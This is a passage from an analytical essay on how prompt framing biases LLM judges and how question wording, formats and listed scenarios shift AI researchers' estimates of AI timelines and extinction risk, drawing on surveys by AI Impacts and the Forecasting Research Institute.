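None of these experiments isolates a compromise effect. The anchoring study shows the judge only one text. Liu and He's decoy was worse than the misleading article, so their study is closer to a test of attraction. Ahmmed and Tuhin added duplicates, and Rajput and colleagues leave tests of compromise and regularity to future work. Tripathi and colleagues come closest, but they did not record whether C or D turned A or B into the middle answer.

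With a small change, their design would work like the three-menu test for streaming plans. Suppose A is a short, simple answer and B is longer and more detailed. The researchers could choose a C that is even more detailed than B, which puts B in the middle, and a D that is even shorter than A, which puts A in the middle. A compromise effect would shift the judge toward B when C is present and toward A when D is present. The researchers would also need to repeat identical prompts to measure noise, and to vary the order of all three answers.

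### Ranking several models in one prompt

A language model can rank ten models' answers in a single call, but the ranking applies only to that set of ten. Adding or replacing a model could reverse the order of two others whose answers haven't changed. Anyone who ranks models this way should keep the set fixed when comparing results over time, shuffle the order of the answers, avoid including several near-identical versions of one model, and leave scores from earlier rounds out of the prompt.

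When ten models answer a question, judging each pair separately removes the influence of the other eight answers, but it takes 90 calls per question if each pair appears in both orders. Typed decision models could make this affordable. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that a typical judging model from 2026 costs 37 times as much per verdict as a typical typed decision model. At that rate, 90 calls to a typed decision model cost about as much as two or three calls to a judging model.

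Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, the cheaper kind of judge, and found that all of them were sensitive to the order of the answers, whereas the five language models from 2026 hardly were. Asking in both orders corrects for order but not for tone. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional style cut a typical typed model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Five of the eight also tended to favor an answer when the prompt claimed that most people preferred it, but none of the 2026 language models met the researchers' threshold for this bias. A claimed majority, like an earlier score, is an outside verdict placed in the prompt, and the anchoring study used older models, so its results should be applied to current judges with caution.

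Comparing each model with one fixed reference model takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 models as the reference on 750 prompts. They measured how closely each resulting ranking correlated with one based on all possible pairs, where 1 means the two orders match. The correlation was 0.96 with Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, as the reference, and 0.82 with o3, the strongest. The weakest models also made poor references.

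A mid-ranked model works best as the reference here for a statistical reason unrelated to the compromise effect. OpenAI's o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts can't be used to compare the other models with one another. A mid-ranked model beats some models and loses to others, which separates them. Even so, 750 prompts may be too few. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting a narrow lead, where one model wins 55% of the prompts that separate it from another, would take about 1,000 prompts with the most informative reference and almost 1,400 with o3.

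## How far question wording changes AI-risk estimates

An earlier score in the prompt can change a judging model's rating of the same text. Respondents to AI-risk surveys also see numbers before they answer, such as a percentage scale, a list of example probabilities or a set of future years. In the most extreme case, asking differently cut the median estimate of extinction risk by a factor of 750,000. In other cases, the median stayed at 5% when researchers reworded the question.

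### Percentages or odds

The most extreme case comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity and also surveyed 912 college graduates. It first asked the graduates for percentages. In a follow-up survey, it gave people from the same sample ten example probabilities and asked them to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance. The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

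| Median estimate by 2100 | As a percentage | As odds, after the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

This is the best evidence that wording can matter a great deal. In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1-in-30-million chance means about 270. A government could reasonably reorganize its priorities in response to the larger figure and ignore the smaller one.

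AI's share of the risk changed much less. The AI estimate was 40% of the total when the graduates answered in percentages and 50% when they answered in odds. This comparison is rough because medians from separate questions don't add up exactly, but the graduates may have had some sense of how the risks compared without a firm sense of how large any of them was.

The institute changed both the format and the examples at once. The examples could have acted as anchors, since the median answer for extinction was close to one of them, the chance of a newborn becoming president. Or the odds format itself could suggest rare events, because people hear lottery chances as odds and election chances as percentages. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader proposed testing these explanations with two groups. One would see rare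 examples written as percentages, and the other would give odds after seeing common examples, such as a 1-in-6 roll of a die. The first group should give tiny estimates if the rare examples caused the drop, and the second should if the odds format did.

Percentages may also distort answers, since people who think in whole numbers have no option between 0% and 1%. Two estimates that differ by a factor of 750,000 can't both be close to the truth, but the experiment can't show which is further off. Ezra Karger, the tournament report's lead author, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low.

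### Whether experts would respond the same way

The tournament's experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, gave their estimates as percentages. The median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, and of extinction caused by AI at 3%. The median superforecaster put them at 1% and 0.38%. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity in the same discussion, expected the odds format to affect both groups less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

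It seems plausible that experts' estimates are less sensitive to question wording than the graduates' were, but they could still change a lot. As the reader who had raised the issue pointed out, experts' estimates could fall by a factor of 10,000 and the change would still be smaller than the graduates'. The experts' 3% for AI would then become about 1 in 330,000.

Nobody appears to have run the experiment on experts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the published account of the tournament, reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, barely moved either side. But the graduates lowered their estimates for reasons other than argument, so resistance to argument may not protect anyone from the effect of a format.

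The reply is also weaker for ordinary AI researchers than for the tournament's experts. About 42% of those experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long discussed existential risk, so many had probably seen such estimates before. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. And 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different final goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as self-preservation. People can have a view on extinction without knowing these terms, and only about 10% of those invited took part. Still, it seems likely that many AI researchers first put a number on the risk when they answer a survey.

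AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers about the future of the field, disputes the concern that respondents enter 5% to mean a tiny chance. The *FAQ* says that people whose real estimate is one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, and that if 5% meant a tiny chance, it would be unclear what other respondents meant by 10% or 50%. It adds that researchers who have thought more about the issue, and so had more time to compare it with other rare events, give similar or somewhat higher estimates.

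The rounding argument applies to people who already have a tiny number in mind, but it can't explain why the graduates' median was 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in the other. They may have had no number in mind until they saw the question. The argument about reflection is weak for a different reason, which is that people who are already worried about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it. The *FAQ* makes a better point when it says that, even if the format did affect researchers' answers, their odds might be less accurate than their percentages.

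### Tasks or occupations

AI Impacts has tested other wording changes on AI researchers. In October 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. It randomly assigned different versions of several questions, including two about when AI will be able to do everything that people can.

One version of the question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about "full automation of labor", which is reached when machines can perform every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In both versions, respondents were told to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, and to ignore work such as jury service where being human is an advantage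 in itself.

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations. Grace and colleagues call the gap between the two estimates surprising and don't know what causes it. Only the version about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The version about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a job that seems very hard to automate could make full automation feel more distant.

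AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* noted that asking about specific jobs first produced much later dates. But the two versions differ in their definitions, the assumption about science and the earlier questions, so the surveys can't show how much each difference contributes. A clean test would ask about high-level machine intelligence with and without the questions about jobs first.

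### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

Grace and colleagues also asked the timing questions in two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents said how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they gave the chance of reaching the milestone within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities format and 34 in the fixed-years format.

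That 17-year difference is larger than the widely reported 13-year drop in the combined forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The drop is probably real, because both surveys combined the two formats. Even the later of the two 2023 estimates was earlier than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers. These are the medians:

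| Question | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within the periods given |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| All occupations | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

In 2023, researchers asked when there would be an even chance of machines doing every task typically answered 20 years, but those asked for the chance within 20 years typically answered only 30%. In 2016, the typical answers were 40 years and, for the chance within 40 years, also 30%. The expected wait halved between the surveys, but the gap between the two question formats seemed to stay about the same.

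For occupations, answers to the two formats differ less than they may appear to in the table. One group reached a 10% chance at 40 years and the other at 50. The fixed-years questions stopped at 50 years, so researchers who expected full automation in 70 years could express that only by giving low probabilities.

### From three answers to one date

Each researcher gives just three points, so analysts have to estimate the rest. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a curve that rises over time and whose form depends on two numbers, a shape and a scale. If F(t) is the curve's probability after t years, they look for the shape and scale that make this sum as small as possible:

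(0.10 − F(5))² + (0.50 − F(20))² + (0.90 − F(50))²

A curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years comes close, giving 10%, 50% and 88%. The researchers then average everyone's curves year by year and find when the average reaches 50%. Both question formats produce curves, so the researchers can combine the answers this way. The combined result for all tasks is 24 years, or 2047.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always match three answers. Adamczewski describes a researcher who put the chance at 90% within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The fit had turned a 1-in-10 chance of a longer wait into 1 in 5,000. The method allows this because it treats the gap between 90% and 99.98% like any other 10-point gap. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass through all three points, but the overall forecast hardly changed.

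How the answers are averaged matters more. If three researchers put the chance of automation by 2050 at 2%, 10% and 90%, the mean is 34% and the median is 10%. Adamczewski took medians and pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, which moved the year when the chance reaches 50% to 2073. The same survey can therefore give a headline estimate of 2047, 2073 or 2116. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean here, so 2073 is better read as another defensible answer than as a correction of 2047.

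Articles that report the survey's timing results mostly give only the earliest date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey. Seven reported at least one of the two timing results. Six of those gave only the result for tasks, and the seventh gave both tasks and occupations.

### Three questions about extinction

The best evidence that estimates stay stable across question wordings comes from the same group of surveys. Each researcher received one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

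| Cause in the question | 2022 median (mean) | 2023 median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | not asked | 5% (14.4%) |

The medians for the two repeated questions didn't change, even though AI Impacts had expanded the survey from two venues to six and ChatGPT had been released between the surveys. A separate question about the overall effects of high-level machine intelligence also had a median of 5% for "extremely bad" outcomes. The median was also 5% among researchers who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so unusually worried respondents can't explain the figure. Arbitrary answers would probably vary more than this.

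Researchers gave higher estimates for extinction caused by losing control of AI than for extinction from AI in general. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one way that AI could cause extinction. The 2023 means differ by 3.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a mechanism seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. Adding a 100-year limit had little effect, either because researchers expect most of the danger to come this century or because they paid little attention to the limit.

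A stable median can also hide changes in individual answers. AI Impacts points out that the 45th percentile was 5%, the same as the median, because so many people gave that answer. Some researchers could therefore lower their estimates without moving the median.

The similar estimates from these three questions are consistent with the odds experiment, because respondents gave all of them as percentages. If answering in percentages raises estimates of rare events, it would have raised all three.

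### Dietterich's objection

Some researchers object to the survey's premises. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He said many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and some required respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence will exist. He also doubted that most respondents analyze the risks carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complained that the survey asked about extinction without naming a mechanism.

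The required assumption probably didn't inflate the results much. The question about overall effects included it, but the three extinction questions didn't, and their medians were the same or higher. Van Erven's complaint is fair, but naming a mechanism might not have lowered the estimates, since the question about losing control produced the highest ones.

The charge that respondents aren't analyzing the risk carefully is harder to answer. Researchers who had worked out a detailed forecast shouldn't give such different dates when the question changes from years to probabilities. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. The *FAQ* likewise treats the numbers as rough estimates whose main use is to disprove the claim that nobody in AI is worried. A 5% median easily disproves that claim, unless researchers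 given odds would answer as the graduates did.

Dietterich's complaint about perspective could be tested with existing data. According to the *FAQ*, half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. If a focus on extinction raises the estimates, this half should have given lower estimates than the other half.

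Who chose to respond could also affect the estimates. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face criticized the omission of AI ethics conferences. AI Impacts kept the invitation vague and paid $50 for a response, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have left in protest at the extinction questions. The *FAQ* acknowledges a more serious problem with interpreting the 5% figure. The wording includes severe disempowerment as well as extinction, so nobody knows how much of the figure refers to literal extinction, and headlines about AI wiping out humanity overstate what the researchers said.

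### Which format has predicted better

Grace and colleagues don't know which timing format is more accurate, but some of the predicted milestones can now be used to check. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) scored forecasts for 32 narrower tasks from the first survey. He used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the milestone was reached, 0 if it wasn't). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

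Levermore judged that AI could do 10 of the 32 tasks by February 2023, and the researchers' forecasts implied about 9. The forecasts scored 0.19, where lower is better. Moving every forecast 1.5 times further away or closer would have worsened the score to about 0.26 or 0.27. This is a good result for the fixed-probabilities format, the only one Levermore could score, because the shortest period in the fixed-years questions was 10 years and ended only in 2026.

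Fixed-years questions tend to produce later dates, but the pattern was weaker for individual tasks. In a sample of ten, Levermore found that the fixed-years format gave a later forecast for five, the same for three and an earlier one for two. The general tendency is therefore not enough to conclude that fixed-years questions would have done worse.

Now that the ten years are up, researchers can score both formats on the same tasks. For writing a song good enough for the US Top 40, respondents asked when the chance of feasibility would reach 50% gave a median answer of 10 years, while those asked for the chance within 10 years gave 27.5%. The first forecast has a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the milestone was feasible by 2026. The second has a squared error of 0.53 if it was and 0.08 if it wasn't. One task is therefore almost no evidence about which format is better in general, but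 the full set of 32 would be a reasonable start.

The researchers surveyed in 2023 seem to have been far too cautious about at least one subject, mathematics. They expected it to take 27 years before AI had an even chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input, and 22 years for routinely proving theorems that top journals would publish. By 2026, AI had already solved long-standing open problems.

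This favors whichever format gave the earlier date, which is usually fixed probabilities. But the 27-year figure combines both formats, so settling the question requires the separate answers for each. Checking so soon also biases the comparison against the more cautious format, because a milestone that AI reaches early counts against that format at once, while one it hasn't reached can't count against a ten-year forecast until 2033. The mathematical milestones also depend on similar abilities, so reaching two is not much more informative than reaching one. A fair comparison would score all 39 tasks from the 2023 survey on a date chosen in advance, including slower-moving ones such as wiring a new house, which researchers put 17 years away.

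Comparing estimates given as percentages with estimates given as odds would not show which format is more accurate for extinction, because nobody can score those forecasts. Researchers could ask experts about rare events with known frequencies, in both formats, and see which answers are closer. *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* discusses the Forecasting Research Institute's plans to measure how well forecasters handle small probabilities and to improve how it asks for them. The format that works better in such tests might not work better for AI, because a new technology has no equivalent of the accident records that show how often lightning kills people.

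### Expert forecasts from 2026

The 2023 AI Impacts survey appears to be the latest with published results. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports more recent estimates from a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. It asked for separate estimates under slow progress, where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans by then.

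| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 5% from AI Impacts. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is much less severe than extinction, but AI could also disempower people permanently without killing that many. Each estimate also assumes a particular speed of AI progress, so calculating an overall risk would require the probability of each scenario.

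The estimate of 0.08% shows that the typical expert on this panel was willing to go well below 1%. This weakens the argument that experts think only in whole percentages when asked for a probability rather than odds. A smaller effect is still possible, and these experts take part in repeated forecasting surveys, unlike most AI researchers.

The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Percentages suit a question like this better because a forecaster can easily express doubt in either direction. Odds might shift the answers somewhat, but someone who thinks such an event is more likely than not has little reason to give odds as low as 1 in 15 million.

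## Whether listed scenarios and categories shape experts' answers

Some questions in AI surveys ask for a percentage, and respondents come up with their own number. Others list the possible answers, such as five outcomes or three scenarios, and respondents choose one or divide 100% among them. Researchers decide how many answers to list and which one goes in the middle, and in ordinary opinion polls both decisions can change the results considerably. It is harder to tell whether they also affect AI experts' answers, because every expert saw the same list on the questions below.

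### Middle answers and scale ranges

Pollsters measure the effect of a middle answer with a split ballot, which offers that answer to only a random half of the sample. Schuman and Presser found that offering a middle answer typically raised the share choosing it by 10 to 20 percentage points, and sometimes by much more (*Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, 1981). Kalton, Roberts and Holt ran six such tests (*The Effects of Offering a Middle Response Option with Opinion Questions*, 1980).

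Some of that increase reflects better measurement. A person who wants the penalties for a crime to stay as they are can't say so if the only choices are "stricter" and "more lenient". *Middle Alternatives and Measurement Validity* (2020) compared four types of question in six telephone surveys and found that leaving out the middle answer harmed data quality for some types, including questions where the middle answer was "about equally".

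Adding a middle answer can't show a compromise effect, because the middle answer is itself the new option. Changing the range of a scale comes closer to showing one, since an answer at the end of one scale can be near the middle of another. *Response scales* (Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues, 1985) tried this with daily television viewing. One group's scale ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than 2.5 hours", and the other's ran from "up to 2.5 hours" to "more than 4.5 hours". Both scales have a boundary at 2.5 hours, so the answers are comparable. Schwarz (1987) reports that 16.2% of people given the low scale said they watched more than 2.5 hours a day, compared with 37.5% of those given the high scale.

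The two experiments had only 132 and 79 participants, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The effect occurs because people take the scale as a hint about what is normal. They assume that its middle represents average behavior and its ends the extremes (Schwarz, 1991). People given the low scale also gave lower estimates of how much television others watch, but they rated television as more important in their own lives, presumably because their viewing was closer to the top of the scale.

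An AI expert who reads descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress could likewise take "moderate" to be what informed people expect. Knowledge of the field should make experts less dependent on such hints, but they can't answer a question about 2030 from memory, as a viewer can answer one about last week's television.

The television scales also differed in how many of their answers were above 2.5 hours. Only one was on the low scale, while on the high scale every answer except the lowest was. If people tend to spread their responses across the available answers, that alone would raise the share reporting more than 2.5 hours on the high scale.

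### The pull toward an equal split

In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen found a similar tendency in probability estimates, called partition dependence. They suggest that people start by giving every listed event the same chance and then adjust too little. Across five studies, the effect was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. AI researchers therefore probably show it too, but less than the public does.

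A simple formula shows how large the effect could be:

reported probability = w(1/N) + (1 − w)p

Here p is the probability the person would give if the list had no influence, N is the number of categories, and w is the weight the person puts on an equal split. In a made-up example, someone thinks a disaster has a 2% chance and w is 0.2.

- With five categories, the person reports 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%.
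- With two categories, "disaster" and "no disaster", the person reports 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 2% = 11.6%.

The same belief produces an answer about twice as high when the list is shorter. But if an expert already gives an outcome more than an equal share of the probability, partition dependence lowers the answer. With three categories, a belief of 50% becomes a report of 46.7%. So if the middle item on a list is also the most likely, partition dependence lowers its reported probability, while a preference for the middle raises it.

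### Five outcomes from good to bad

This formula could apply to a question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Grace and colleagues asked researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point and say how good or bad its long-run effect on humanity would be. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the results for 2,704 of them.

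| Outcome | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as humanity flourishing much more | 23% | 10% |
| Good on balance | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| Bad on balance | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 9% | 5% |

The means aren't far from an equal split of 20% each, but this is weak evidence of partition dependence because averaging the answers of optimists and pessimists would also even them out. Individual answers are more informative. Under the formula, a person with any pull toward an equal split would give every outcome at least w/5, which is more than zero. But 36% of respondents gave zero to at least one of the two extreme outcomes.

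Grace and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey of 524 AI researchers by Baobao Zhang and others, which used the same five outcomes. The median probability for "extremely bad" was 2%, so at least half of those researchers had a w of at most 0.1, and many may have had a w of zero.

The comparison with the survey's direct questions about extinction is more suggestive. Those questions asked for one probability, which in effect divides the future into two categories. Mean answers ranged from 14.4% to 19.4%, well above the 9% for "extremely bad" on the list of five. If anything, the differences in wording should have made the five-outcome figure higher, because that question assumes that advanced AI will exist and "extremely bad" can include outcomes less severe than extinction or permanent disempowerment.

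Applying the formula to the two means gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. For the version about "future AI advances", which had a mean of 16.2%, the equations are

9 = 20w + (1 − w)p

16.2 = 50w + (1 − w)p

The solution is a w of 0.24 and an underlying mean of about 5.5%. A formula with two unknowns can usually be made to fit two numbers, so this solution doesn't confirm the formula. If every researcher had a w of 0.24, the median should also have been about 7 points higher on the extinction question, but both medians were 5%.

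A minority of researchers could have caused the whole difference. Suppose about a quarter of them had no real view and split their answers evenly, giving 20% to each of the five outcomes in one question and 50% to extinction in the other, while the list had no effect on the rest. The means would differ as they do, and the medians would barely move. The raw data could show whether this happened, because AI Impacts says nearly all respondents answered both types of question. Alternatively, having to divide 100% may make people think about good outcomes before they settle on a figure for the bad ones, which might improve their estimates.

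A split sample would provide better evidence. One group could see the original five outcomes, and another could see "extremely bad" divided into human extinction and other similarly bad outcomes. The two parts should add up to the original figure, but with the earlier invented values, the total would rise from 5.6% to 8.3%. A third group could see "extremely good" divided in two, which would lower the figure for "extremely bad" to 4.9%. Listing extinction separately might also remind people of dangers they hadn't considered, but dividing the good outcome wouldn't.

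Comparisons between years are more reliable because AI Impacts kept the same list of categories. The mean probability for "extremely bad" fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the number of categories can't explain that drop.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The sharpest dispute about listed answers concerns a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. One question in the first wave described three scenarios for the end of 2030.

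| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software work | AI can do about half of 8-hour jobs | AI can do almost all jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better than AI |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels a publisher would accept with normal editing | Novels that could win a Pulitzer |
| Research | Good literature reviews, few original solutions | Rapid but incremental advances, with human assistants | Years of work done in days, weeks or months |
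| Household robots | Slowly make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, with occasional help | Do so in any US home as well as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

The instructions told people to consider what AI could do, not how widely it would be used. A capability counted only if AI was about as reliable as a human professional and cost no more.

Respondents estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario "as best matching the general level of AI progress". The average expert answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 14% and the public gave it 26%. All three groups gave moderate progress the highest percentage.

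### Whether the slow scenario was slow enough

Yarrow Bouchard objected to the survey's list of scenarios within days of its release, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025). Bouchard considered the slow scenario close to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. Experts who expected less progress than that had no answer to choose, because the list had no lower scenario and no "none of these" option. Bouchard wanted the lowest scenario to be one in which AI stagnates or improves only modestly.

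The strongest evidence for this objection concerns robots, but it supports the objection only in part. Forecasters on Metaculus, a site whose users tend to expect fast progress, did not expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032. The robots in the slow scenario are less capable than that, since they are slower than most people, need a consistent environment and occasionally need human guidance.

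Others found the slow scenario unambitious. Connacher Murphy, the report's lead author, replied in a personal capacity under Bouchard's post that some respondents thought AI had already reached that level. In their written reasons, one expert thought moderate progress was "completely achievable even today" with better integration of existing systems, except perhaps for the robots, while another thought that meeting any of the criteria for moderate or rapid progress would take a "massive paradigm shift". These experts disagreed about what AI could do in 2025 as well as about where it was going, and their answers combine the two.

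Parts of the slow scenario have since proved too cautious. It described AI that rarely finds original solutions to difficult problems, but in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution, found by AI agents, to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. In LEAP's second wave, the median expert had given AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. The solution weakens the claim that the slow scenario was far too ambitious. It doesn't show that the list had no effect on people's answers, since a list can shift answers toward the truth.

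Murphy defended the question on several grounds:

- "Best matching" covers futures beyond either end of the list, so someone who expects stagnation can choose "slow".
- More scenarios would take longer to read, and tired respondents give worse answers.
- The survey was a collection of questions, and others covered a wider range.

The point about "best matching" addresses the complaint that some people had no valid choice, but not the complaint that the list itself may change what people expect. Schwarz (1990) describes "question constraint", in which people assume they have to work with the answers provided, so few would complain that a scenario was missing. If the middle of a scale suggests what is normal, people who accept "slow" as the low end may take "moderate" as the sensible forecast.

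The survey's question about AI's overall effect by 2040 covered a wider range than the three scenarios, with more room at the low end. Respondents gave a probability to each of six levels, from a leading brand of windshield wipers to an event on the scale of the rise of humans. Experts gave 32% to the top two levels, almost the 33% that an equal split would produce, but only 15% to the bottom two, so they weren't splitting their answers evenly. These results can't show how the three scenarios affected experts, because the question was about a different year and about impact instead of capability.

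### Why one version of the question can't settle it

Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued that the results counted against a large effect. The average expert gave the "slow" scenario only 28%. Tereick reasoned that if experts had found that scenario wildly ambitious, they would have put much more weight on it, because it was the lowest one available.

Bouchard replied that this argument would work for any result. If experts had given "slow" 95%, someone could have said that they had obviously seen through the wording. Bouchard aptly compared the survey to a drug trial with no control group. A panel that really expects moderate progress and a panel that expects less but moves toward the middle of whatever list it sees could both give 28%, 49% and 23%. Only a different list would distinguish them, because only the second panel's forecast would change.

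Comparing groups who saw the same list can offer only weak hints. An equal split would give each scenario 33%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 14%, experts 23% and the public 26%, which is the order one would expect if people with less forecasting skill or knowledge leaned more on an equal split. Murphy and colleagues note that this was one of the few questions on which the public expected faster progress than the experts did. By contrast, the public's median forecast for the share of work hours in which people would use generative AI in 2030 was 10%, and the experts' was 18%.

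The six-level question doesn't fit this pattern, because the public gave the top two levels 22%, further from an equal split than the experts' 32%. The public may also have misunderstood the question about scenarios, which was several pages long.

### Predicted votes reported as probabilities

In the survey, the average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the closest match to the world. The original report incorrectly described this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario. A predicted share is different from a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote is different from a 55% chance that the candidate will win.

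The pseudonymous forum writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025), shows how far apart the two numbers can be. The following example adapts titotal's figures. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert also expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't, perhaps because some are easily impressed. The average predicted vote is then

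0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

So a careful expert who believed the chance of rapid progress was 23% would have answered 36%. An expert with the same view of the panel who answered 23%, the published figure, would have believed the chance was only about 4%. If that expert instead expected 5% of panelists to choose "rapid" wrongly, the same answer would imply a chance of 21%. The survey didn't collect the information needed to choose between these readings.

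The best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. In this example, 36% is best under squared error, which rewards predicting the average. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two results. titotal reports that the institute uses squared error, but doubts that many respondents did this calculation during a long survey. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted to misreading the question. Some people probably gave their own probability of each scenario, while others predicted the vote.

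The panelists who vote in 2030 are supposed to choose from the same three descriptions. A respondent who expects them to favor the middle one should predict a high share for "moderate", even without sharing that preference. The 49% could therefore include experts' own attraction to the middle option, their guess that panelists will be attracted to it, or neither.

The institute asked about votes because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count votes and score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, another of the report's authors, added that the group's judgment may be more trustworthy than that of one stubborn expert. After the criticism, the institute changed the wording, and by early December 2025 the report said the average expert thought 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario. Karger also pointed out that each of the report's main findings rested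 on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that the error didn't invalidate the rest of the report.

The institute used slow and rapid progress again in its 2026 risk survey, but only as conditions for its questions about catastrophe. Nobody had to choose between scenarios, so a preference for the middle one couldn't affect the answers. The 28%, 49% and 23% from the first wave are predicted votes, so they can't be used to combine those estimates into an overall risk.

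### Questions where the middle answer didn't win

AI researchers don't always prefer the middle option in a list. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked them which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

| Preferred rate of progress | Share |
|---|---|
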